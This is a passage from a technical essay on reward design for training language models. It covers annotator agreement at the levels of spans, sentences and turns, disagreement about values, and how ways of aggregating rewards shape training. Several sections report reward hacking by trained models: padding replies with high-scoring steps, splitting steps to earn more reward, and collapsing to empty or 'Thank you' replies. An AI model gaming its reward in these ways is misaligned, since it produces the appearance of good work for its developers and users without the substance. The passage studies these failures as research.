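where $s$ is a span's start, $e$ its end and $\ell$ its length. The two highlights of the suggestion to hide the keys start two words apart and end together, and their lengths add up to ten words. Their disorder is $(2/10)^2=0.04$, so the near miss costs 4 per cent as much as an unpaired span. Two six-word spans that sit side by side start six words apart and end six words apart, which gives a disorder of 1. The program still pairs them, because leaving both unpaired would cost 2. Krippendorff also devised versions of alpha for unitizing, which means dividing a continuous text into units, but they rely on intersections between spans and do not pair spans up in this way.

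Paired spans with different labels also add disorder, so a low gamma may come from disagreement about the boundaries, the labels or both. *CuRIAM* reports an average gamma of 0.67. Kasner and colleagues cite a gamma of 0.31 for experts who marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. They calculate their own F1 scores both with and without requiring labels to match, and the difference shows how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

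Label agreement can also look better than it should if researchers calculate it only where the boundaries match. In *ClaimPT*, annotators agreed well on who made a claim, when, and in which words, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.93, but these scores cover only the claims that both annotators had found. A study of advice might similarly report strong agreement on how serious each fault was while leaving out every fault that only one annotator noticed.

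Translation errors give some idea of which faults different people mark in the same place. In one of the datasets that Almaghout and colleagues analysed, pairs of human annotations reached an F1 of 0.51 when any overlapping error counted as a match. When the type of error also had to match, the score was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording, 0.07 for wording inappropriate to the context and 0.00 for the wrong register (level of formality). The last two are the most similar to problems of tone in a supportive reply, but they were rarer than mistranslations, so their scores are less certain.

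Language models can also get boundaries wrong by misreporting the position of the text they quote. When Almaghout and colleagues asked four models to highlight errors and state their positions, at least 80 per cent of the positions did not match the quoted words, so the researchers had to search for those words in the text. A developer who uses an AI judge to highlight parts of a conversation should also locate the quoted words by searching before measuring the judge's agreement with anyone.

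### From highlights to fixed units

Wu and colleagues encountered both kinds of disagreement in 2023, when they built the question-answering dataset for their fine-grained rewards. Two workers marked the errors in each of 300 answers. The exact boundaries of their highlights rarely matched, even though the researchers had asked them to keep every highlight as short as possible and had chosen the project's 15 workers from about 70 who took a qualifying test.

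Converting the highlights into labels on fixed units removes many of these near misses, because a sub-sentence counts as irrelevant if any highlight for irrelevance overlaps it. Both highlights of the suggestion to hide the keys fall inside the same sub-sentence, so they produce the same label. But the conversion can also magnify a small difference. A highlight that runs one word too far, into "and speak to her doctor later", marks that sub-sentence as faulty too.

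Agreement was much higher when measured on fixed pieces. The workers agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, 92 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85 per cent of the time on whether a whole answer was missing information.

These percentages do not allow for chance, and Wu and colleagues give no kappas. Their label counts allow a rough estimate. They obtained 7,379 sub-sentences with an error of the first type and 8,059 without, so about 48 per cent had one. If both workers used the labels at that rate, then

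$$P_e=0.478^2+0.522^2\approx 0.501,\qquad \kappa\approx\frac{0.83-0.501}{1-0.501}\approx 0.66$$

The same calculation for factual errors uses 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without one. For missing information, it uses the 75 per cent of answers that workers marked as incomplete.

| Error type | Unit | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
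| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Factual error | Sentence | 92% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 63% | 0.60 |

Workers agreed slightly more on missing information than on irrelevance before the correction for chance, but less after it. Three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, so two workers guessing at that rate would agree on most of them.

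The kappas are only approximate because the counts come from data prepared for training reward models, not from the 300 answers alone. Before counting, the researchers removed highlights for irrelevance shorter than five words and left out sentences whose only fault was of the first type. Leaving out those sentences probably makes factual errors look more common than they were. If 20 per cent of all sentences contained a factual error, instead of the 32 per cent in the counts, the estimated kappa for factual errors would fall from 0.82 to 0.75.

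The size of the unit and the question changed together, so these results don't show that the sentence is the best size to judge. Workers could check factual errors against the passages they were given, but to judge irrelevance they had to decide which background details a reader needs, and to judge completeness they had to notice what was missing. They also looked for factual errors only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. A fair comparison would use the same question at all three sizes. Workers judging whether advice is disrespectful would have no passage to check it against, so their agreement may be closer to the figure for irrelevance than to the figure for factual errors, whatever the size of the unit.

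Researchers can also keep the original annotations and pool them into larger units. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), annotators labelled individual comments, and the researchers then compared their labels for whole subthreads (branches of a discussion). The average agreement score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 among experts and from 0.36 to 0.54 among crowd workers. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) found a similar rise after pooling each annotator's sentence labels over a whole article. After pooling, two people who find the same fault in different sentences count as agreeing. Pooling is reasonable when the reward will cover a whole turn anyway, but it doesn't show that people judge a turn more consistently when they rate it directly.

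### Changing the size but not the question

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating whether a summary is faithful to its source, using 120 long summaries of short stories and biomedical articles. In one, three annotators each gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, three annotators marked whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they marked as supported.

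Krishna and colleagues conclude that annotators agree more when they make fine-grained judgements. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same story summary averaged 18.5 when they judged the whole summary and 6.8 when they judged clauses. For biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases.

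Part of the fall comes from arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than one overall rating. Suppose the annotators never read the source and accept each clause at random with a probability of 80 per cent. With 20 clauses, the standard deviation of their scores would be

$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{20}}\approx 9$$

This is close to the figures for clauses, although these annotators agree on individual clauses no more than chance predicts. When Krishna and colleagues used only half the clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30 to 40 per cent. If the errors were independent, halving the number of clauses would raise it by 41 per cent, although each annotator also received a different half.

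The better evidence that annotators agreed on individual clauses is their Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for biomedical articles. There is no matching kappa for whole summaries, so we can't conclude from these figures that the smaller unit helped. The biomedical comparison also used different people to judge clauses and whole summaries, because the researchers worried that judging clauses would influence later overall ratings. The choice of annotators can matter a great deal. In a preliminary test of finding planted errors, crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience reached 0.71.

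*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) ran a better controlled comparison and found that the effect of size depends on the question raters are asked. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers to real patients' medical questions, with three physicians to each answer. The same physicians judged whole answers in some batches and single sentences in others, always with the full answer in view. The researchers compared the sentence ratings sentence by sentence, and also combined them into a verdict on the whole answer, so that one incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect and one relevant sentence made it relevant.

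| Question | Randolph's kappa, whole answers | Randolph's kappa, sentence judgements (two scoring methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it agree with current medical knowledge? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Does it address the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a medical fact within one sentence, but needs to read several pieces of text together to judge relevance. The physicians' comments support this, since they felt that judging individual sentences made their ratings more accurate but was harder when context mattered. Whether a refusal is considerate probably depends on context in the same way.

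The table uses Randolph's kappa, so it shows less about how size affects real agreement than its large differences suggest. Average correctness ratings for sentences ran from 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly every sentence was rated correct. If two physicians independently rated 97 per cent of sentences correct and the rest incorrect without reading any of them, Randolph's kappa for a three-point scale would be about 0.91, while Cohen's would be about 0. Uneven labels may also explain part of the fall in agreement on relevance, because whole answers received high relevance ratings more often than single sentences did.

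The size of the unit also changed the ratings. Doctors' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated whole answers, but 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. The doctors' answers were shorter than the language models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who saw whole answers mistook length for quality. Smaller units may also remove this kind of bias in personal advice, where a long reply can seem more caring than a short one.

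Physicians agreed poorly about risks at both sizes. To say that an answer fails to communicate a risk, a physician has to think of a warning that isn't there. Bologna and colleagues propose checklists of risks to help with this. Two people judging the reply about the keys could agree on every boundary and every clause's label, but still disagree about the reply because only one of them noticed the missing warning about insurance.

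## Agreement when the judgement is about values

Nobody can look up whether a counsellor showed enough respect, the way a physician can look up whether an answer matches current medical knowledge. Counselling researchers have worked with such judgements for decades. Much of their work concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people who are unsure about a change, such as drinking less, to voice their own reasons for making it. Researchers label counsellors' individual remarks and also rate whole sessions, so this work provides evidence at both scales.

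### Remarks and whole sessions in counselling

A coder labels remarks by dividing a transcript into utterances, each expressing one complete thought, and giving each utterance a code such as "open question" or "advise with permission". To rate a session, the coder listens to all of it and scores qualities such as empathy, often from 1 to 5. The MI spirit score averages the ratings for collaboration, support for the client's autonomy, and evocation, which means drawing out the client's own reasons.

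In *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020), two people coded 12 sessions. Kappa was 0.77 for counsellors' remarks that followed motivational interviewing (MI), 0.69 for clients' statements in favour of change and 0.65 for statements against it. The intraclass correlation for MI spirit was 0.53. This measure estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than differences between raters, and 1 means perfect agreement.

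Agreement seems higher for the smaller unit, but kappa and the intraclass correlation are not on the same scale. The judgements also differ, since a code records what the counsellor did and a session rating records how well they did it. An intraclass correlation can also be low because the sessions were alike. Across the study's main sample of 62 sessions, MI spirit had a mean of 3.88 and a standard deviation of only 0.28, so even small differences between raters would have lowered the correlation.

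In *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, two raters counted each kind of remark in weight-loss consultations and also rated each consultation as a whole. The paper measures agreement on both with the intraclass correlation, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Judgement | What the raters judged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Single remarks, then counted | 0.86 |
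| Simple reflections (repeating or rephrasing what the client said) | Single remarks, then counted | 0.83 |
| Direction (keeping to the goal of the consultation) | Whole consultation | 0.83 |
| Empathy | Whole consultation | 0.53 |
| Remarks that go against the method | Single remarks, then counted | 0.37 |
| MI spirit | Whole consultation | 0.33 |

Agreement was high on some measures and low on others for both sizes of unit. The raters agreed well on how much information an adviser gave and on how well the consultation kept to its goal. They agreed poorly on MI spirit and on remarks that go against the method, such as confronting the client or giving unwelcome advice. One rater counted an average of 8.2 such remarks per consultation and the other 4.8. Agreement on support for autonomy, the quality most relevant to hiding the mother's keys, was so poor that the paper lists the scale as not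 reliable and gives no figure. The sample was small and the estimates are rough (the 95 per cent interval for MI spirit runs from −0.62 to 0.72), but they suggest that what raters are asked to judge affects agreement more than the size of the unit does.

In *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014), coders marked empathy and the spirit of motivational interviewing on individual talk turns, although researchers traditionally rate both once per session. Three coders worked through the same 31 sessions about alcohol or drugs. They agreed less on abstract qualities such as empathy than on questions and reflections, which have typical wordings. Atkins and colleagues analysed only the talk-turn codes for empathy, so their results don't show whether the coders would have agreed even less about whole sessions.

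Most of these figures leave out disagreement about where to divide the talk. In the study by Hogan and colleagues, the first author divided all the transcripts into utterances. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, the first author also did this before students coded the transcripts. Atkins and colleagues let each coder divide the talk turns but measured agreement on the codes in each turn, so two coders could divide a turn differently and still be counted as agreeing.

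Macdonald, Khullar and colleagues (2023), in *Say you'll be there*, measured agreement on boundaries separately from agreement on how to code the units. They recorded pairs of student friends talking about a personal problem and divided the talk into thought units by intonation, pauses and shifts of thought instead of grammar. Two coders agreed on 90.6 per cent of the points where units started and ended. The coders reached a kappa of 0.96 on which units concerned the speaker's own problem, but that is a judgement about topic, not values.

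Agreement can be weak even when the percentage is as high as 90.6. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, two student assistants decided how many units each of 5,190 written answers about dieting contained. They agreed on 92.5 per cent of the answers and disagreed on 391, but kappa was only 0.47 because most answers contained a single unit. After the first author settled all the disagreements, the assistants sorted the units into categories with a kappa of 0.88.

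### Turns and whole conversations with chatbots

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) directly compares ratings of single turns with ratings of whole conversations. It uses 400 conversations, each about 30 turns long, between students and four chatbots. Crowd workers rated eight qualities, including emotional understanding, from 1 to 5, both for whole conversations and for each of the chatbot's turns. In other tasks, they answered yes-or-no questions about each turn, such as whether it reacted appropriately to someone's emotions. A second worker repeated the work on 100 of the conversations.

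Workers agreed more on most of the yes-or-no questions than on most of the ratings, whether the ratings covered a turn or a conversation. The size of the unit being judged cannot alone explain this, because the turn ratings and the yes-or-no answers both covered turns. Training may explain part of the difference. Before answering the yes-or-no questions, workers practised on three conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and had to do well on the third. The paper describes this training only for the yes-or-no questions.

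*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) gives agreement figures for 1,634 chatbot turns from 108 of these conversations. It does not correct them for chance, but it reports how often workers answered yes, which is enough to estimate kappa.

| Question about a turn | Observed agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state an incorrect fact? | 95.2% | 0.65 |
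| Does it ignore what the user just said? | 92.0% | 0.57 |
| Is it empathetic? | 77.1% | 0.51 |
| Does it lack empathy? | 86.3% | 0.44 |
| Does the chatbot contradict itself? | 93.1% | 0.41 |

After the correction, workers agreed about as well on empathy as on self-contradiction, even though self-contradiction sounds like a matter of logic. But the conversations were small talk about things like pets, music and school, where showing empathy often meant acknowledging that homework can be stressful. People may agree less about what empathy requires in a conversation with a woman who is thinking of hiding her mother's car keys.

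Agreement was lower for whole conversations. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.26 for crowd workers who rated a chatbot's emotional understanding over a whole conversation, about half the estimates for empathy in single turns. Rating single turns may have raised agreement, but the form of the question and the training also differed. The choice of raters also made a difference. Three chatbot developers reached an alpha of 0.59 on the same question, although only 25 conversations had ratings from two of them.

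Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, kept the unit fixed and changed the number of categories. They labelled 443 user turns for feedback on the assistant's previous reply, and two of them labelled the same 54 or so of the 109 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated positive from negative, and 0.60 when they split negative feedback into four types. Only 5 of the 443 turns contained more than one type, such as a message that praised an answer and then asked for the rest of it.

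A turn therefore seems a suitable unit for user feedback, but that doesn't make it suitable for an assistant's replies. The reply about the keys contains sympathy, a refusal and advice, and a judge might want to score each differently. Agreement that a user was pleased also doesn't mean the reply was good. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

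### Whole replies

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI does not correct these figures for chance agreement. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians called half of the replies desirable, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called 80 per cent desirable.

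Annotators can also compare two replies instead of judging one. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked three students to choose the better reply in each pair, with no ties allowed. The students agreed 70 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 86 per cent on harmlessness. If these figures are averages over pairs of annotators, and each reply was equally likely to win, the kappas would be about 0.40 and 0.72.

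The higher figure for harmlessness may depend on which replies the annotators compared, because it is easier to agree that a reply should refuse than to agree on the best way to refuse. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on harmlessness, GPT-4's choices matched people's 89.1 per cent of the time on an older benchmark that contrasts refusals with harmful replies, but 78.0 per cent of the time on RMB, which also includes pairs of harmless replies where one offers more guidance.

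None of these studies compares turns, sentences and clauses on the same value-laden conversations. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues judged both whole answers and sentences, but the answers were medical and no one judged clauses. We therefore have no direct measurement of whether people agree more about how respectful a clause is than about how respectful a reply is.

### Errors and differences in values

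Suppose two annotators disagree about whether "You could hide the keys tonight" is respectful. One of them may have skimmed the reply and missed the suggestion. Or the instructions may not specify whether the reply should be respectful to the daughter, who asked for advice, or to the mother, who owns the keys. Or the annotators may have read everything and understood the question the same way, but disagree about whether safety justifies overriding the mother's decision.

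Smaller units can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement. An annotator who has to label this clause can't overlook it, and a developer can replace the general question with a narrower one, such as whether the clause suggests acting without the mother's agreement. Both annotators would probably say yes. They would still have to decide whether such a suggestion deserves +1 or −1, and their values differ on that.

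Codes for motivational interviewing have the same limitation. The kappas reported by Hogan and colleagues show that trained coders can apply a manual consistently, not that they agree the manual is right. A coder would probably label the suggestion about the keys "advise with permission", because the daughter asked whether to hide them. A coder who thinks the advice is wrong could give it the same label, and the label would not record that nobody had asked the mother.

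Clearer tasks can also reduce errors without any change to the unit. In the first pilot for *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, annotators had to track four to nine labels at a time, and many found this too demanding. Finch and colleagues then divided the work into tasks with one to four labels each. Among annotators with a graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations also changed between the pilots. A developer who splits replies into clauses and simplifies the instructions at the same time could easily credit the improvement to the smaller unit.

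Smaller units can also make a difference in values look less important than it is. Suppose two annotators label the seven clauses of the reply about the keys and disagree only on the clause about hiding them tonight. They agree on six of the seven clauses, or 86 per cent, but if each considers that clause decisive, they disagree completely about the reply. They could disagree in this way about a hundred similar replies and still report 86 per cent agreement. The clause labels do show where they disagree, which a single score for the reply would not.

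Training annotators can remove both errors and differences in values from the data. The workers in the chatbot study had to match the researchers' own labels on a practice conversation, and those who made three or more mistakes could not do most of the tasks. This test makes sense for spotting a repeated question. If the practice conversation had included advice about a parent with dementia, the same test could have excluded people for giving more weight to the parent's independence. The remaining workers would agree more, partly because the researchers had chosen people who agreed with them.

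Repeated questions can help distinguish labelling errors from disagreements about values. If an annotator gives the clause −1 today and +1 next week, at least one of the labels is probably an error, unless the annotator has changed their mind. If the annotator rejects every suggestion to override a relative's wishes, even after the developer has clarified the instructions, the disagreement is probably about values. Zhou and colleagues built one source of such disagreement into their task by asking each annotator to choose the five most important features from a list of those a good reply might have. Two careful annotators could then choose different replies because they had chosen different features.

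### Averaging labels or keeping them apart

A policy needs one number for each unit of reward, so developers who collect several labels have to combine them or choose between them. Combining them works well if the disagreements are errors. If three annotators each label a clause correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time:

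$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Combining ratings can reduce the effect of disagreement between evaluators. Finch and colleagues found that students, crowd workers and developers often rated the same conversation differently. But when the study compared chatbots by their average ratings, the groups other than the developers usually found differences of similar size. Atkins and colleagues likewise suggest that coders' errors partly cancel out when researchers add up the codes for a whole session.

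Differences in values don't cancel out in this way. Suppose ten people score the suggestion to hide the keys. Seven give it +1 and three give it −1, so the average is 0.4. A bland remark that four people score +1 and six score 0 also averages 0.4, although nobody objects to it. A majority vote would give the suggestion +1 and discard the three objections.

Training a reward model on comparisons has a similar effect. Under the formula in Lambert's standard recipe, if 70 per cent of choices favour one reply, the reward model learns to score it $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ points higher than the other. The gap is the same whether every annotator chooses that reply 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of annotators always choose it and the rest never do. In the second case, the gap depends on whom the developers hired. If seven family carers preferred one reply and three people with early dementia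 preferred the other, hiring more people with dementia might reverse the result.

The people who take part in a conversation can also judge it differently from those who read it later. In the study of evaluator groups, the students who had talked to the chatbots rated the chatbots' emotional understanding. Their ratings agreed only weakly with those of the other three groups, with alphas of 0.12 to 0.24. A pooled average would treat the student's rating as one among several, even though only that student knew how the conversation had felt.

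Some researchers remove disputed cases instead. Zhou and colleagues tested their AI judge on a "golden set" of pairs on which all three annotators agreed. On harmlessness, the judge matched people's choices 97.6 per cent of the time in this set and 78.0 per cent in their ordinary sample. The samples contained different pairs, but some increase is to be expected because the golden set excludes cases that divide people. A judge could therefore score very well on such a set and still take one side in every dispute about values.

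The alternative is to store each annotator's labels separately. DICES, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, does this for safety ratings and includes demographic details about the raters. Developers can still average separate labels, and they can also check whether the same people keep objecting to the same kind of advice, which they couldn't recover from an average. Finch, Paek and Choi kept the two workers' answers apart when they tested automatic judges, because some of the questions depend on interpretation. They compared each judge with each worker and then averaged the two results. Atkins and colleagues trained their model on every code that any of the three coders had given to a talk turn, which preserves minority opinions but also mistakes.

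Separate labels require more opinions on each clause, since one or two are too few to reveal a pattern. It is also hard to decide how to group the labels. For emotional understanding, students who had only read the conversations reached an alpha of 0.17 with one another, but 0.40 with the developers. The samples were small, but the result suggests that a group's average may not represent a shared point of view. Carers and people with dementia may likewise disagree within their own group as much as with the other.

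With separate labels, developers still have to decide what the policy should learn about a clause people disagree about. If they gave the clause a score of 0, GRPO would still make the suggestion to hide the keys more likely whenever the whole reply scored above its group's average. They could leave the clause's tokens out of the update, but the policy would then largely keep whatever tendency it already had to suggest hiding the keys.

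## How the number of units changes what is rewarded

Suppose the developers label the clause "You could hide the keys tonight" unacceptable and every other clause of the reply about the keys acceptable. A sentence or turn is unacceptable if it contains that clause. Each acceptable unit scores +1 and each unacceptable unit scores −1. The score for the whole reply then depends on how the developers divide it into units and how they combine the unit scores.

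| Unit | Number of units | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Sentence | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Turn | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Training depends only on how replies to the same message compare, so the way a reply is divided changes the training objective only when it changes which reply scores higher. Suppose the assistant had written only "This is hard to face. You could speak to her doctor first." Both sentences are acceptable, and each is a single clause. If the developers add up clause scores, the original reply beats this one 5 to 2. If they add up sentence scores, the two replies tie at 2. If they score whole turns, the original loses −1 to 1. The judge's opinion of the suggestion to hide the keys is the same in all three cases.

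When replies are scored by their mean, changing the unit can also change which of two replies scores higher. A reply of five one-clause sentences, one of them unacceptable, has a mean of 0.6 by clauses and by sentences. The original reply scores higher than that by clauses (0.71) but lower by sentences (0.50).

### Returns, advantages and discounting

The return is the total reward from a given unit onwards:

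$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for unit $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 1, the return from the first unit is the sum of all the rewards. The return from the clause about hiding the keys tonight is then −1 + 1 = 0, because the clause about the doctor follows it and has a reward of 1. If the developers split the text into sentences instead, both clauses belong to one unit with a return of −1.

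The advantage measures how much better a choice is than what the policy usually does at that point:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after writing unit $a$ when the text so far is $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ before that choice. If the expected return is 2 from the point where the policy suggested hiding the keys, a return of 0 gives an estimated advantage of −2. In the basic update formula, $\Psi$ is usually an estimate of the advantage. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of $V(s)$.

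Discounting applies once per unit, so dividing the same text into smaller units discounts a delayed reward more. If a user calms down four replies after a helpful remark, and each reply has ten clauses, a discount factor of 0.95 leaves $0.95^4\approx 0.81$ of the reward's value when the unit is a turn, but only $0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$ when it is a clause. To keep the same discount over the same text, developers who divide it into ten times as many units would need a factor of $0.95^{1/10}\approx 0.995$. Discounting also gives the policy an incentive to reach a final reward of +1 in fewer units and to postpone a final penalty.

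### What sums encourage

When scores are summed, each acceptable unit adds a point. The assistant could add "You're clearly a caring daughter" and "Please look after yourself too", which would raise its sentence total from 2 to 4 without changing the suggestion that the judge rejected. It could also gain a point for the same content by splitting the sentence about the benefit and drawback of hiding the keys into two.

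*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of padding in mathematics. A small model was trained with a reward for the right final answer plus a process reward model's score for every step. It wrote more and more steps and became less accurate than a model trained on final answers alone. One solution included steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and reached a return of 146.42. Some later steps were a single word or an emoji. Padding in a supportive reply may be harder for a judge to notice, because a kind remark can seem appropriate almost anywhere.

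Padding can also consist of accurate sentences. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a program scored each sentence of a small model's reasoning for faithfulness to a supplied text, and the model learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The researchers then penalised each sentence for its similarity to the most similar earlier one. That could be a poor rule for emotional support, where repeating a reassurance may help.

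A reward for everything before the first mistake has a similar weakness. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to number their steps in mathematics problems, and rewarded the text of a failed solution up to its first incorrect step. The models learned to split a large faulty step into many small ones, so that more of the text came before the error. Leaving the last part of the correct text unrewarded greatly reduced the number of steps. An assistant trained this way could write "There is something you could do tonight. You could hide the keys." If hiding the keys were bad advice, the first sentence would still earn a reward, which it could not have done as part of the second.

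Whether summing step rewards encourages long or short replies depends on the sign of the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as one possible step reward. This is never positive, so even good steps lower the total, and the sum encourages short replies. For example, seven clauses that are each 95 per cent likely to be acceptable total $7\times\ln 0.95\approx -0.36$, while one such clause scores about $-0.05$.

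Gao and colleagues' *Clip* method removes the reward for padding. It subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 1, acceptable units in the running reply earn 0 and the unacceptable one earns −2, so the total is −2 whether the unit is a clause, a sentence or a turn. But if a reply contained two unacceptable clauses and the unit were a sentence, the policy could halve the penalty by putting both clauses in the same sentence.

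A limited bonus for writing more steps need not lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward gave a mathematics model three points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines and a higher share of arithmetic than its incorrect ones. The researchers found no sign of simple padding, although they could not rule out subtler tricks. The bonus stopped growing at three lines, whereas a reward summed over units keeps growing with each unit added.

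### Means and minimums

Averaging removes the incentive to add harmless sentences to a reply that has no faults, since its mean is already 1. But adding them to a faulty reply still raises its mean. For example, adding 13 acceptable clauses to the reply about the keys would raise its clause mean from 0.71 to 0.90.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this in mathematics. Their reward for a correctly formatted solution was

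$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps were correct according to a process reward model, and $y$ was 1 if that model accepted the whole solution. The policy divided simple operations into ever smaller steps. A problem that it had solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with additions spread over several lines. If one step were wrong in each version, splitting the rest would raise $k/n$ from 0.95 to 0.97. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that the researchers compared.

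*P2S* (2026), a question-answering method, uses a weighted mean in which later steps count for more, so that a model can explore or correct itself early on. In a supportive reply, the same weights would make the opening sympathy count least.

When the lowest unit score sets the total, adding harmless units cannot make up for a bad one. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with adding up the scores when training on mathematics. For the minimum rule, they gave each step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and gave later steps zero. On a 7-billion-parameter model, training with sums collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average test score was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Training with minimums remained stable for more than 200 training steps, and the average score reached 49.3.

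In one example, a model trained on the sum of its step scores gained reward for planning a solution and lost it for the faulty working that followed, so the easiest way to score well was to plan without solving anything. A supportive assistant trained this way might similarly learn to sympathise without giving advice.

The minimum only postponed the problem. At about step 270, the model trained on process rewards alone began to give empty replies or replies like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The reward model scored these words highly because it processed text from left to right and could not take into account that nothing followed them. Adding answer-key rewards for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but value-laden conversations have no answer key. A judge of support might also find nothing unacceptable in a reply that says only "Take care".

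The minimum in the table is −1 at every unit size because larger units inherit the clause's label. Real judges don't always label units this way. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues rated doctors' answers as less correct when judging them whole than when judging them sentence by sentence. Random errors also make the minimum depend on the number of units. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of acceptable units, independently of one another, a faultless reply has a 5 per cent chance of rejection as one turn, 19 per cent as four sentences and 30 per cent as seven clauses. Because each added unit raises the chance of rejection, the assistant is encouraged to say less.

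How a reply is divided also determines which words are penalized. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, dividing the running reply into clauses gives the first six clauses a return of −1 and the advice to speak to the doctor a return of 0. Dividing it into sentences instead gives that advice a return of −1 as well.

Choosing between these rules involves a value judgement, because a sum or mean lets six considerate clauses outweigh a disrespectful one and a minimum doesn't. Yin and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the task and the data, but they use two themselves. They train the reward model on the mean of a reply's segment scores, because preferred replies in their data seemed better on average, and then train the policy on the sum. A reply with four segments scoring 0.5 each has a higher mean than one with ten scoring 0.4, but a lower sum (2 against 4), so the two rules can favour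 different replies. Yin and colleagues also subtract the typical reward for a segment's position before training the policy, which should reduce this conflict.

### Rewards that telescope

Rewarding smaller units need not change the objective. Yin and colleagues divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens, so a reward of 1 on a five-token segment becomes 0.2 per token and the total stays the same. Developers can also keep the total the same when they judge each unit separately, if they reward each unit by how much it changes a single score of the text so far.

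Suppose a judge scores the reply about the keys from 0 to 10 as the assistant writes it. The score starts at 0 and is 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 3 and 4 after the seven successive clauses. It drops at the refusal, recovers when the assistant mentions the insurer, and drops again at the suggestion to hide the keys tonight. Each unit's reward is the score at its end minus the score at its start.

| Cut | Rewards in order | Total |
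|---|---|---|
| Clauses | +2, +1, +2, −1, +2, −3, +1 | 4 |
| Sentences | +2, +3, +1, −2 | 4 |
| Turn | +4 | 4 |

If $\Phi(s_k)$ is the score after unit $k$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last score minus the first. A harmless sentence that leaves the score at 4 gets no reward. The assistant also can't gain by upsetting the user and then consoling her, because the drop in score cancels the recovery. Guo and colleagues' segment credits and MICA's reward for reducing the user's distance from the desired state both have this form.

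Rewarding only improvements would stop losses from cancelling gains. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a learner controlled a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

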